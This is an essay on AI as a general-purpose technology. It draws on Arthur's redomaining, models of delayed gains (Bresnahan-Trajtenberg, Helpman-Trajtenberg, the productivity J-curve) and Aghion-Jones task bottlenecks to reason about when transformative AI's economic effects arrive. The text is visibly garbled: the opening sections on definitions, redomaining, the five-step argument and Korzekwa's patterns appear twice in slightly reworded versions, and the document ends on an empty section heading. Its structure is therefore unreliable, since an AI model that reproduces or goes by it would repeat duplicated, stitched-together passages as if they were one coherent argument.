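# AI as a general-purpose technology: what past technologies suggest about how fast transformative AI arrives

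## The argument and its terms

A general-purpose technology is one that most of an economy comes to use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. Many scholars now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to join them, and people use the comparison to argue about how soon AI will transform the economy. Steam engines and electric motors took decades to change the economy after the first working versions. If AI is a technology of the same kind, its large effects should also lag behind its abilities. The length of that lag is harder to determine, and it depends on several claims that people often treat as one.

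Most inventions lack at least one of the three marks. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the light bulb as an example. It raised productivity growth while its use was spreading. Once the market was full, output per hour stayed at its higher level, but the bulb stopped adding to growth. A general-purpose technology raises productivity growth for longer because other people keep building on it, with new products, cheaper processes and different ways of running a firm.

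The economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors define a general-purpose technology as one that starts with much room for improvement and only eventually acquires wide use, many uses and many spillover effects (benefits that reach people other than its makers and buyers). *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) adopts a version of this definition that allows for long periods when a technology spreads but measured productivity barely changes. Because the definition already includes some delay, calling AI a general-purpose technology isn't separate evidence that AI will be slow. That conclusion still requires evidence that AI behaves like other general-purpose technologies.

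### Domains and redomaining

The vocabulary for how a technology takes over old work comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, mainly from chapter 8 of his book *The Nature of Technology* (2009). Arthur begins with single devices, which he regards as combinations of existing ones. His book excerpt *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?* follows the triode, a vacuum tube with a third electrode, which Lee de Forest was trying out in the early 1900s. De Forest hoped it would amplify radio signals, but on its own it did not. In 1911 and 1912 several engineers combined it with other circuit parts to make a working amplifier. Further combinations led to radio transmitters, receivers and broadcasting. The tube could also act as a switch, representing 0 or 1, so it became a building block of early computers. These developments took about four decades, and hardly any of them were apparent from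 the original tube.

Arthur places the domain, a family of related devices, methods and know-how such as heat engines, industrial chemistry or electronics, between the single device and the whole stock of technology. A domain has no single inventor or date of invention. In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 138*, Arthur dates the arrival of electronics from about 1905 to the 1960s.

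Redomaining means meeting an existing need with the tools of a different domain. At airline check-in, for example, a kiosk now often issues the boarding pass and tags the suitcase, as a clerk used to do, but the passenger's needs haven't changed. *Where is technology taking the economy?* (Arthur, 2017) opens with a check-in at Oslo Airport during which Arthur met no human being.

An account of the book on HackerNoon gives Arthur's larger example, the move of heavy freight from canals to railways in the 1830s. A better barge still has the limits of a boat. A train runs on wheels, so it doesn't have those limits, but it also forces changes in the technologies around it. Arthur says in the interview that goods took about two weeks to get from London to Bristol before the railway, and about four hours by rail.

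In Arthur's account, industries encounter a domain, pick out the parts they can use, and combine those with what they already do, so he avoids saying that they "adopt" it. Around 1970, for example, computer-based banking came from combining banks' knowledge of how to keep accounts and make transfers with computers' ability to do arithmetic and store the results. Each industry does this at its own rate, and the full process takes decades, partly because it depends on what Arthur calls "deep craft", the practical knowledge of what works, what has already failed and whom to ask. People carry this knowledge in their heads, and a region without the experience can't quickly copy it.

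None of this gives a numerical estimate of adoption time. Arthur's account explains why banks and hospitals adopt the same domain at different times, but not how long either should take.

### The argument in five steps

The argument about AI has no single author. It draws on Arthur, on the economics of general-purpose technologies, and on a debate among forecasters about when AI will change the world. The closest thing to a full statement is Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), an essay by Jason Crawford, which makes most of the moves without using the terms "general-purpose technology" or "redomaining". As numbered steps it runs like this:

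1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. AI mostly serves needs that people already meet in other ways, so it spreads mainly by redomaining.
3. Each of those needs has a capability threshold, the level of performance, reliability or cost at which AI becomes worth using for it.
4. Crossing a threshold starts a lag, the time until a large measured effect appears in the field concerned.
5. So the large effects of AI come later than the capabilities that produce them.

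During the lag, the technology spreads among the people and organisations that could use it, a process called diffusion. They also have to make complementary investments, which means spending on the reorganisation, training, data, buildings and further inventions that the technology needs before it yields a return.

Thresholds exist because few people replace a working method with one that is worse and costs more. The thresholds for different uses of a single technology can be very far apart. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 suited mine pumps, because pumping needs only back-and-forth motion and coal is cheap at a mine. Factories needed smooth rotation, locomotives needed a much lighter engine, and farm work needed one lighter than steam engines ever became. As the Roots of Progress essay points out, farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after Newcomen.

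History also suggests that a new technology usually starts out below most of its thresholds. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a research group that collects cases of technological change, found that first versions are nearly always terrible. The first steam crossing of the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed completely after three weeks, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save its first patient. Improvement then tends to be quick. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than fifteen years after the laser was invented in 1960.

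I would not put much weight on these patterns as laws, and neither does their author.

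## The argument and its terms

A general-purpose technology is one that most of an economy comes to use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. Many scholars now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to join them, and the comparison has led to a debate about when AI's large effects will arrive. Working steam engines and electric motors existed for decades before they changed the economy. If AI is the same kind of technology, its large effects should also lag behind its abilities. The length of that lag is harder to determine because it depends on several claims that people often treat as one.

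Most inventions lack at least one of the three marks. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb, which raised productivity growth while its use was spreading. Once the market was full, output per hour stayed at its new, higher level, but the bulb no longer added to growth. A general-purpose technology raises growth for longer because other people keep building on it, with new products, cheaper processes and different ways of running a firm.

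The economist Richard Lipsey and his co-authors define a general-purpose technology as one that starts with much room for improvement and only later comes to have wide use, many uses and many spillover effects (benefits that reach people other than its makers and buyers). *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) adopts a version of this definition that allows for long periods when a technology spreads but measured productivity barely changes. Because the definition already includes some delay, calling AI a general-purpose technology isn't separate evidence that AI will be slow. Someone still has to show that AI behaves like earlier general-purpose technologies.

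### Domains and redomaining

The vocabulary for how a technology takes over old work comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, mainly from chapter 8 of his book *The Nature of Technology* (2009). Arthur begins with single devices and regards each as a combination of devices that already existed. *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, an excerpt from a book by Arthur, traces the history of the triode, a vacuum tube with a third electrode, which Lee de Forest was testing in the early 1900s. De Forest hoped it would amplify radio signals, but it did not do so on its own. In 1911 and 1912, several engineers combined it with other circuit parts to make a working amplifier. Further combinations produced radio transmitters, receivers and broadcasting. The tube could also act as a switch, with open and closed representing 0 and 1, and it became a building block of early computers about four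 decades after de Forest's experiments.

Arthur uses the term "domain" for a family of related devices, methods and know-how, such as heat engines, industrial chemistry or electronics. A domain is broader than a single device but narrower than the whole stock of technology, and it has no single inventor or date. In a podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 138*, Arthur dates the arrival of electronics from about 1905 through the 1960s.

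Redomaining means meeting an existing need with the tools of a different domain. At airline check-in, for example, a clerk used to issue the boarding pass and tag the suitcase. Now a kiosk often does both, though the passenger's needs are the same. Arthur (2017) opens *Where is technology taking the economy?* with such a check-in at Oslo Airport, during which he met no human being.

A HackerNoon account of the book gives Arthur's larger example, the move of heavy freight from canals to railways in the 1830s. Trains run on wheels, so they escape the limits that even a better barge has as a boat, though they also force changes in the technologies around them. Arthur says in the interview that goods took about two weeks to get from London to Bristol before the railway and about four hours by rail.

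Arthur says that industries encounter a domain, pick out the parts they can use, and combine those with what they already do. He avoids saying that they "adopt" it. Around 1970, banks knew how to keep accounts and make transfers, and computers could do arithmetic and store the results. Computer-based banking combined the two. Each industry does this at its own rate, and the full process takes decades, partly because it depends on what Arthur calls "deep craft", the practical knowledge of what works, what has already failed and whom to ask. People carry this knowledge in their heads, and a region without the experience can't quickly copy it.

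Arthur's account explains why the same domain reaches banks and hospitals at different times, but not how long it should take to reach either.

### The argument in five steps

The argument about AI has no single author. It draws on Arthur, on the economics of general-purpose technologies, and on a debate among forecasters about when AI will change the world. The closest thing to a full statement is Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), an essay by Jason Crawford, which makes most of the moves without using the terms "general-purpose technology" or "redomaining". As numbered steps it runs like this:

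1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. AI mostly serves needs that people already meet in other ways, so it spreads mainly by redomaining.
3. Each of those needs has a capability threshold, the level of performance, reliability or cost at which AI becomes worth using for it.
4. Crossing a threshold starts a lag, the time until a large measured effect appears in the field concerned.
5. So the large effects of AI come later than the capabilities that produce them.

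Diffusion is the technology's spread, during the lag, among the people and organisations that could use it. They also have to make complementary investments, which means spending on the reorganisation, training, data, buildings and further inventions that the technology needs before it yields a return.

Thresholds exist because few people replace a working method with one that is worse and costs more. The thresholds for different uses of a single technology can be very far apart. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 suited mine pumps, because pumping needs only back-and-forth motion and coal is cheap at a mine. Factories needed smooth rotation, locomotives needed a much lighter engine, and farm work needed one lighter than steam engines ever became. As the Roots of Progress essay points out, farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years after Newcomen.

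A new technology also tends to start below most of its thresholds. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022), a survey for the research group AI Impacts, found that first versions almost always have very little practical value. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed completely after three weeks, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient. Improvement then tends to be quick. The intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than fifteen years after the laser was invented in 1960.

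These are rough patterns. Korzekwa did not test them statistically, his sample leans towards technologies with clear measures of progress, and he thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of his claims is mostly wrong. He also names an exception, the first nuclear weapon, which worked as a weapon straight away because wartime secrecy and scarce material led its designers to solve the practical problems first.

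The claim about lags is based on history and has an economic explanation, that reorganising a factory or an office takes time and money. Applying it to AI is a guess. Past lags depended on how quickly people could redesign workplaces and learn new trades. AI that only helps workers probably won't change that speed much, but AI that replaces them, or does the engineering needed for its own installation, could shorten the lag a great deal. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give a more modest reason to expect a shorter lag, that AI plugs into information technology firms already own. Crawford would presumably reply that somebody still has to redesign the surrounding system. He also cites limits listed by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic: physical reality, the need for data, the complexity of some problems, and social constraints.

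The claims that AI is a general-purpose technology and that it mostly serves existing needs are about AI itself. Evidence can partly settle the first, but the second seems shakier because Arthur expects digital technology to produce whole industries that nobody had thought of. Where no older method exists, AI has no existing performance to exceed, so the threshold may be low.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, go further and treat prominent disputes over whether advanced AI will transform society as subjective, philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change more than about the technologies themselves. That fits the dispute over lags well, but it fits the dispute over thresholds less well because people can measure whether a system does a given job well enough.

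### Arthur on AI

Arthur applied his ideas to AI in the 2017 essay, some years before the current generation of language models. He describes a digital revolution that changes character about every twenty years. Integrated circuits brought fast, cheap calculation in the 1970s and 1980s, and networks connected computers in the 1990s and 2000s. From about 2010, cheap sensors produced huge amounts of data, and engineers developed algorithms to make sense of it.

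By intelligence he means something limited: making the right associations, or sensing a situation and acting appropriately, as a jellyfish does when it closes around food. He argues that this ability has moved from the heads of human workers into algorithms that any business can use. He compares the change with printing, which took information out of monastery manuscripts and made it public, and he sees no reason to expect a smaller effect this time. In one of his examples, a Chinese phone app recognises a shopper's voice, checks bank accounts and credit history, and offers a loan within seconds. The lender has rebuilt the whole task from ready-made pieces rather than just automating the loan officer's work.

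Two points in Arthur's essay complicate the argument from history. He presents AI as a phase of the digital domain, so it is unclear when to start measuring the lag. If it starts with computing, firms have been making complementary investments since the 1970s and part of the lag may already be over, but if AI is a new domain, most of the lag is still ahead. The algorithms he describes were also narrow, and one that could read lips could not recognise faces. A general model that handles many kinds of task might cross several thresholds with one improvement, and the history of the steam engine is of little use in predicting that.

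Arthur's essay puts past adjustment at 30 to 50 years, "or arguably a century or more". This is the time Britain took to get safety laws, decent housing and sanitation after the industrial revolution had already raised production, so it doesn't measure the delay between a working machine and its economic effect.

### What counts as transformative

Forecasters usually ask about transformative AI, a term with several competing definitions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collect four. Holden Karnofsky's, from 2016, requires a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Allan Dafoe's requires AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe define it as advanced AI systems whose long-term impacts may be as profound as those of the industrial revolution. Michael Horowitz defines it by ability instead, as AI that can go beyond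 a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find all four somewhat ambiguous, so they propose three levels. Each requires "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo.

| Level | Reach of the change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One sector of society, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
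| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life, with a broad rise in productivity as one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Equally broad, and extreme enough to shift measures of human progress and well-being radically | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

From here on, "transformative AI" is used in Karnofsky's strong sense, the bottom row of the table. This exposes a mismatch in the argument, which takes its lags from technologies in the middle row, such as electricity, but tries to date an event in the bottom row. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no agreed case of a single technology producing change on that scale. Such change seems to have come from clusters of technologies, along with other social factors. They add that AI may itself be more like a cluster, since one set of methods is used for language processing,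 computer vision and robotics.

### Two dates

"When will transformative AI arrive?" can mean when systems will be capable of transforming society, or when people will be able to see that society has changed. The definitions don't clearly separate the two. Karnofsky's requires a transition to happen, while Dafoe's requires only that one could. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone deliberately include "potential" in all three of their levels, because nobody can be certain of a system's impact in advance.

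Other authors also switch between the dates. Convergence Analysis' *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* chooses the term because it focuses on social impact, but then links it to "competent" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a level of ability. The *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”* moves from an economic transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution to predictions about when AI will match human thinking. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor keep the dates separate. In Normal Tech's *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that even after general-purpose AI reaches some agreed level of ability, industries will need many complementary innovations before they benefit.

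For any one need the relation is simple:

date of the large effect = date of crossing the threshold + lag

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI becomes good enough for most office work in 2030. The large effect comes in 2033 if the lag is three years and in 2060 if it is thirty. The history of technology is direct evidence about the length of that lag. It bears only indirectly on when AI becomes good enough, because AI research is itself a field where AI has thresholds to cross, and a lag there would delay later capabilities.

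The date of the effect also depends on what people measure. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts goods and services at their prices, so a free email that replaces a paid letter can lower it. Arthur imagines an economy in which machines provide everyone with everything they need for free, and GDP is zero. AI's benefits might therefore never appear in GDP. Early figures can even move in the opposite direction from the eventual effect. The Roots of Progress essay cites an American agricultural census of 1860 that noted an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". The number rose because railways carried goods over long distances and horses still had to take them the rest of the way.

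The same argument therefore has two opposite uses. Crawford uses it to support long timelines. He guesses that the transition will take decades, although he expects a great deal of growth in the end and considers sustained double-digit rates "not-crazy". Narayanan and Kapoor also expect transformative effects "on the timescale of decades". Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes this passage and adds that before ChatGPT most people would have thought decades quite fast.

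The argument also explains why an observer might see little just before a large change. If AI has recently crossed many thresholds and the lags have not ended, the economic statistics will look much as they would if AI were not good enough yet. Korzekwa's cases also suggest this, since a poor first version often came shortly before rapid improvement.

This limits what sceptics and enthusiasts can infer when statistics show no large effects from AI. Anyone who takes this as proof that AI is not yet capable is assuming that lags are short, so a person who believes that lags last for decades can't use it as evidence against AI's capability.

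## Economic models of why the gains come late

How much AI could shorten the delay before its own gains arrive depends on what causes the delay. Trials and legal approval, for example, might take as long as before. Economists have built formal models of the main possible causes: inventors and users who wait for each other, a shortage of compatible parts and programs, valuable work that the statistics omit, and tasks that the new technology doesn't change.

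### Inventors and users who wait for each other

The best-known formal model of general-purpose technologies comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). In the model, one company makes the technology, such as computer chips, and many industries buy it. The chip company decides how good the chips will be, and each industry decides how much to spend on inventing things that use them, such as a hospital records system or a controller for a car engine. Bresnahan wrote in *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge* (2002) that information technology is worth little until somebody invents useful applications for it.

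The model assumes that better chips make it more profitable to invent applications, and that better applications make it more profitable to improve the chips. It also assumes that the two sides deal with each other only by buying and selling, so neither collects the full value of what its effort does for the other. The maker picks a quality z, an industry picks a level T for its own technology, and each of them maximises

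own share of the joint gain − own cost of invention

Nobody maximises the joint gain minus both costs, though that would leave the two sides best off together.

A simple example with invented numbers shows the consequence. Suppose the maker and the industry equally split a joint gain of 3z + 3T + zT, and their costs are z² and T² respectively. The zT term makes each side's effort more valuable when the other side does more. The maker does best with z = (3 + T)/4, and the industry with T = (3 + z)/4. Both conditions hold only when z and T equal 1, which gives a gain of 7, costs of 2 and a net gain of 5. If both had chosen 3, the net gain would have been 27 − 18 = 9.

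The industry can't fix this by going first. If it raised T to 3 alone, the maker would improve z only to 1.5, and the industry's profit would fall from 2.5 to zero. So both invest too little. They also invest late, because each side waits for the other to move before taking its next step. Starting from nothing, the two sides in the example get close to the low levels where they settle in about three moves, or about twelve years if each move is a four-year product generation. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg add that difficulty forecasting the other side's plans can slow everyone down further.

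Another loss arises when many industries buy the same technology. When a hospital buys more chips, it gives the chip company a reason to improve them. Carmakers benefit from the improvement but don't pay the hospital for prompting it.

For AI, the makers are the companies that train models, and the buyers are the hospitals, banks and law firms that have to build tools, prepare data and test the results. The economic model predicts the quickest gains where one firm both makes and uses the AI, as when an AI company writes software with its own models, because that firm keeps the value its tools add. It predicts slower gains among small, scattered users who can't tell what next year's AI will do. When an AI developer spends heavily before customers have shown they will pay, it isn't holding back investment, so most of the delay comes from the users.

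Long contracts, shared plans and large early buyers would shorten the wait for gains. American military and space agencies were large early buyers of semiconductors.

AI is most likely to undermine the assumption that users must spend heavily on their own inventions. Making this complementary work cheaper speeds up progress but doesn't settle who gets paid for it. Suppose AI halves the industry's cost in the example. T then rises from 1 to about 2.1, and z rises from 1 to about 1.3 because the maker now has a better customer. But the best joint choice also moves, to z = 6 and T = 9, so the two sides fall further short of it than before.

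"Too late" here means later than would be best if only gains and development costs mattered. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman in which gradual adoption, and so some of the delay, may be best for society, because a transformative technology can do uncertain harm that its adopters don't fully bear.

### Enough components to be worth switching

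Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg came closest to formalizing the threshold claim in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998). Producers in their model already use an old general-purpose technology, which has many components made to work with it. When a better technology arrives, it has no components, and producers do better to stay with the old one until people have developed enough of them.

Output with either technology is

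output = λ · n^((1−α)/α) · X

Here λ is the quality of the technology, n is the number of different components that work with it, and X is the total quantity of components in use. α, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily one component can stand in for another. A producer that spreads X evenly uses X/n of each component, so each contributes (X/n)^α and all n together contribute n^(1−α) · X^α. Raising that sum to the power 1/α gives the expression above.

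With α = 0.5, the exponent on n is 1, so output is λ · n · X. If the old technology has a quality (λ) of 1 and 100 components (n), a new technology with a quality of 2 matches it at 50 components, because 2 × 50 = 1 × 100. One with a quality of 4 needs only 25. Producers switch once the new technology has more components than it needs to match the old one.

The result depends heavily on α, which nobody can read off a technology in advance. In general the new technology needs

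n(new) = n(old) · (λ(old)/λ(new))^(α/(1−α))

For a technology twice as productive, this gives 71 components when α is one third and 25 when α is two thirds. When α is 0.9, one component is more than enough because the components are close substitutes. The wait is therefore long only if the components can't easily replace one another.

If developers add five components a year, the technology that needs 50 sits unused for ten years, although it was better from the day it arrived. Meanwhile the people who develop components aren't making goods. Output and productivity grow slowly or even decline until the switch, and only then does growth pick up. Each new general-purpose technology sets off the same two-phase cycle. Helpman and Trajtenberg simulated the model over a wide range of values and analysed the results statistically, rather than deriving algebraically how the cycle responds to every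 assumption. They say only that the record of electrification, and "perhaps" that of computers, may support the pattern.

In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg drop the simplifying assumption that the whole economy switches to a new technology at once. They let sectors adopt at different times and use the transistor as their historical case. The economy goes through a two-phase cycle as each sector adopts, followed by a spell of sustained growth. They also find that the order of adoption affects welfare. If AI follows this pattern, national statistics could show several small slowdowns and recoveries instead of the single takeoff that people often look for.

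The model also complicates the previous section's approach of adding a lag to the threshold date. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, most of the waiting happens before producers cross the threshold, which depends on the components as much as on the technology. An AI system could score well on every test of legal reasoning and still be below the threshold for a law firm that has no secure link to its files, no way to check citations and no insurance for mistakes. Dating the threshold from test scores alone will put it too early and overstate the lag that follows.

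Whether AI's rapid improvement brings the gains sooner depends on how much carries over between models. In the formula, each new technology needs its own components. If every new AI model made the existing components useless, yearly releases would force producers to start again each time, and they would never reach 50. In practice, a firm can often put a newer model behind the same software, so it makes more sense to treat successive models as one technology with a rising λ. If λ starts at 2 and doubles to 4 after four years, producers then need only 25 components, which they reach in year five instead of having to wait until year ten for 50.

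The wait is also shorter if components from earlier technologies work with AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that AI connects to existing information technology, which in the model means that n starts above zero. If 30 of the old components also work with AI, developers need only 20 more, which takes four years at five a year.

The model assumes that the components are developed by people, who are scarce, and AI could make that assumption false. If AI wrote 50 components a year, the ten-year wait would fall to one year, and the dip would shrink because fewer workers would leave production. But some components are not software. Suppose ten of the 50 are things like staff training and new liability rules, and people still finish five of those a year. The wait would then be at least two years, however fast the other 40 arrive.

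### The productivity J-curve

In the component model, producers put off using the technology. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018; journal version 2021), firms start using it early but look less productive in the statistics at first. The paper starts from Robert Solow's 1987 remark that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

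Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. The manager moves five of them to redesigning how the firm works, and the other 95 make 95 units. A statistician still counts 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 5%. But the five have spent the year developing new routines, training colleagues, and building software that fits the business. If these assets are worth the five units the firm gave up, its true output is still 100. The statistician misses them because they have no price and appear on no balance sheet.

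Later the five workers return to production and the asset starts to yield a return. At 10% a year, it adds half a unit, so the firm now makes 100.5 units with 100 workers. Measured productivity rises above its starting level, but part of this rise is also a measurement error, because the firm is using an input that nobody counted. A plot of the error over time dips and then rises, roughly like the letter J.

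In this example the firm takes ten years to earn back one year's dip. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assume that, at the margin, such assets are worth what they cost, so the early understatement and later overstatement of the productivity level cancel out over the long run. The curve describes when AI's benefit becomes visible, but by itself gives no estimate of how large the eventual benefit will be.

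For growth rates, the paper's equation, written for one type of capital, is

true productivity growth − measured productivity growth = (m − 1) · s · (g_I − g_K)

Productivity here means total factor productivity, the part of output that measured labour and capital don't explain. The multiplier m is the value a firm gains for each dollar of measured investment, including the unmeasured assets that come with it and the cost of fitting in new equipment. In the paper's notation, m is λ/z, but these symbols have different meanings from the λ and z in the earlier models. The other terms are s, investment's share of output; g_I, the growth rate of that investment; and g_K, the growth rate of capital.

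Suppose m is 10, the investment is 1% of output and grows by 10% a year, and capital grows by 3%. Measured growth is then too low by 9 × 0.01 × 0.07, or about 0.6 percentage points a year. If investment growth slows to 3%, the same rate as capital, the error disappears, even though firms are still building unmeasured assets. If investment stops growing, measured growth is too high by about 0.3 points. Measured growth is therefore too low only while investment grows faster than capital, however high the level of investment.

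To estimate m, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the assets on American companies' books with the companies' stock market value. Each dollar of research and development is associated with roughly two to three dollars of market value. This spending has grown steadily for decades, so it barely distorts productivity figures.

Software and hardware give different results, but the evidence is thinner. The paper had no similar company data for them, so it tried several multipliers, guided by an older estimate of about $12 of market value per dollar of computer capital (standard error about $4). With a multiplier of 10, adjusting for software alone raises the level of productivity at the start of 2017 to 18.2% above the official figure, and the gap was still growing. Adjusting for hardware alone raises the level at the end of 2016 by 4.4%. Hardware investment had slowed by then, and the hardware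 error had started to make measured growth slightly too high.

These estimates need stock prices to be about right. If investors overvalue technology companies, the method counts their mistake as hidden capital.

The paper also contains a result that should make people careful about using J-curves to explain away bad statistics. American productivity growth fell sharply after 2004, and hidden investment seems a natural explanation. Adding the hidden assets for research, software and hardware gives these annual rates:

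| Total factor productivity growth | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 1.63% | 0.40% | 1.23 points |
| With hidden assets added | 2.53% | 0.85% | 1.68 points |

Accounting for the hidden investment boom raises estimated growth in both periods, but it raises it more in the earlier one, so the slowdown is larger. This calculation assumes a constant multiplier, and a higher one in recent years would change the result.

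Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much unmeasured work on AI could explain the fall in GDP growth from 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17% in 2010–2017. The shortfall was worth about $107 billion in 2017. Companies had invested $26–39 billion in AI in 2016, so they would have had to do $2.70 to $4.10 of unmeasured work for each dollar invested. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered that plausible for 2017, but not for earlier years, when firms were spending far less on AI.

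The model predicts that firms adopting AI in earnest will look less productive for a while, and researchers have since looked for this dip in data on individual firms. The model doesn't predict how long the dip will last, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that low interest rates could prolong it by encouraging investments that pay off more slowly. A dip also doesn't prove that gains are coming. If the five workers spend their year on a project that fails, measured productivity falls by the same 5%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention Robert Gordon's rival explanation, that the promise of the technology is unfounded, and early productivity figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

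The delay would be shorter if firms could copy working redesigns from each other or buy them ready-made. According to the paper, if firms did not have to transform their processes, a new general-purpose technology would raise output immediately and measurably. AI that did the redesigning would come close to this, because the five workers would stay in production and the dip would shrink to whatever the firm paid for the AI. This would break the assumption that a firm must take measured labour and equipment away from production to build its hidden assets.

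However, the statistics might not show the improvement well. When hidden assets produce more hidden assets, the uncounted inputs and outputs partly offset each other. In an extreme case described in a footnote to the paper, firms turn mainly to this kind of production, and productivity measurement "starts to lose its value". An AI that designs better AI systems for a firm's internal use would be an example of a hidden asset producing more hidden assets.

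A shortage of clever designers probably isn't the main obstacle to redesign either. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, summarise a 2025 model by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb that treats advanced AI as a sudden supply of geniuses. Geniuses are most useful for problems that aren't routine, but most firms have arranged their work so that such problems seldom need solving. Until managers change this, much of the new talent goes unused. An AI could plan a better workflow in an afternoon, but someone with authority would still have to approve it and reassign staff.

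### Bottleneck tasks

Even a firm that has finished reorganising may gain less than AI's abilities suggest, because AI speeds up only some of the firm's work. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built this into a model of growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Production in their model requires many tasks that substitute poorly for one another. Over time, machines take over more tasks, and people do the rest.

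The harmonic mean is a convenient special case:

output = 1 / average of (1/x)

where x is the amount of each task that gets done. A small x makes 1/x large, so the task with the least work done on it drags down the total. Let workers start with one unit of each task, so that output is 1. Now AI makes half of the tasks free, in unlimited amounts. For those tasks 1/x is zero, while for the others it is still 1. The average is one half, and output doubles.

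Output only doubles if everyone stays in their current job, but half of the workers then have nothing useful to do. If they move to the remaining tasks, those tasks get two units each, 1/x falls to one half for each of them, the average across all tasks falls to one quarter, and output reaches four times its original level. So half of the final output depends on people changing jobs. If retraining takes ten years, output doubles quickly, then takes a decade to double again, even though the technology already works perfectly.

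When a share f of the tasks becomes free, output rises to 1/(1−f) times its original level if the workers who did those tasks stay where they are, and to 1/(1−f)² times if they move to the remaining tasks. The table also covers the case where tasks must be done in fixed proportions, like one driver per bus, so that output equals the amount done of the scarcest task.

| Share of tasks that become free | Harmonic mean, workers stay | Harmonic mean, workers move | Strict proportions, workers move |
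|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 100 times |

With strict proportions and workers who stay put, there is no gain at all until AI does every task.

Making AI much better at the same tasks raises output far less. If AI makes half of the tasks ten times as productive and workers stay on the same tasks, output rises by a factor of 1.8. If it makes them a hundred times as productive, the factor is 1.98. No further improvement can take it past 2, so AI's measured abilities at those tasks could keep rising while output barely grew.

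According to Agrawal and colleagues, Benjamin Jones reached a matching conclusion in a 2025 paper on research and development: covering many tasks matters more than extreme ability at a few. They report that he expects physical experiments, regulatory approval and adoption by people to remain constraints even with unlimited AI intelligence. Similar limits may apply to the research that produces better AI.

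Under the same formula, AI can also look like a continuation of ordinary economic growth. Suppose machines take over 1% of the *remaining* human tasks each year and workers move freely. Output then grows by about 2% a year indefinitely, close to the long-run growth rate of American income per person. Aghion and his co-authors treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process that has run for about two centuries without causing explosive growth. For AI to double output in ten years this way, it would have to take over about 29% of the remaining tasks in that time.

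The table only partly supports the usual argument that bottlenecks justify modest expectations. If AI freed 99% of tasks, output would eventually be a hundred times higher even with strict proportions and free movement of workers. The gains are also concentrated near the end. In the column where workers move under the harmonic mean, freeing the first half of the tasks raises output by a factor of four, and freeing the next 40% raises it by a further factor of 25. An economy in the middle of this process could grow at a fairly ordinary rate shortly before it grows very fast. Ruan describes 2026 work by Charles Jones as contrasting an explosive future with one limited by bottlenecks, and attributes the wide range of views in this literature partly to different assumptions about how many tasks AI covers and how strongly those tasks depend on each other.

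Faster retraining would shorten the delay, and so would extending AI to the tasks that hold up the others. A firm could also eliminate a bottleneck task. The model assumes a fixed list of tasks, but redomaining often changes the list. For example, moving freight by rail instead of canal removes the need for lock-keepers. AI can also add tasks, since someone may have to check its work.

If AI can also do the complementary work, the assumption that some necessary tasks stay with people fails. When f equals 1, the formula gives infinite output, which means that something outside the formula has become the limit, such as energy, materials, computing power or the time an experiment takes. Agrawal and colleagues summarise a 2025 model of labour in such an economy, in which Pascual Restrepo separates "essential work" from "accessory work". In the model, labour's share of income approaches zero even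 though people still have some economic role. Bottlenecks hold growth down in the long run only if people keep tasks that the rest of production can't do without.

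## Whether AI passes the tests for a general-purpose technology

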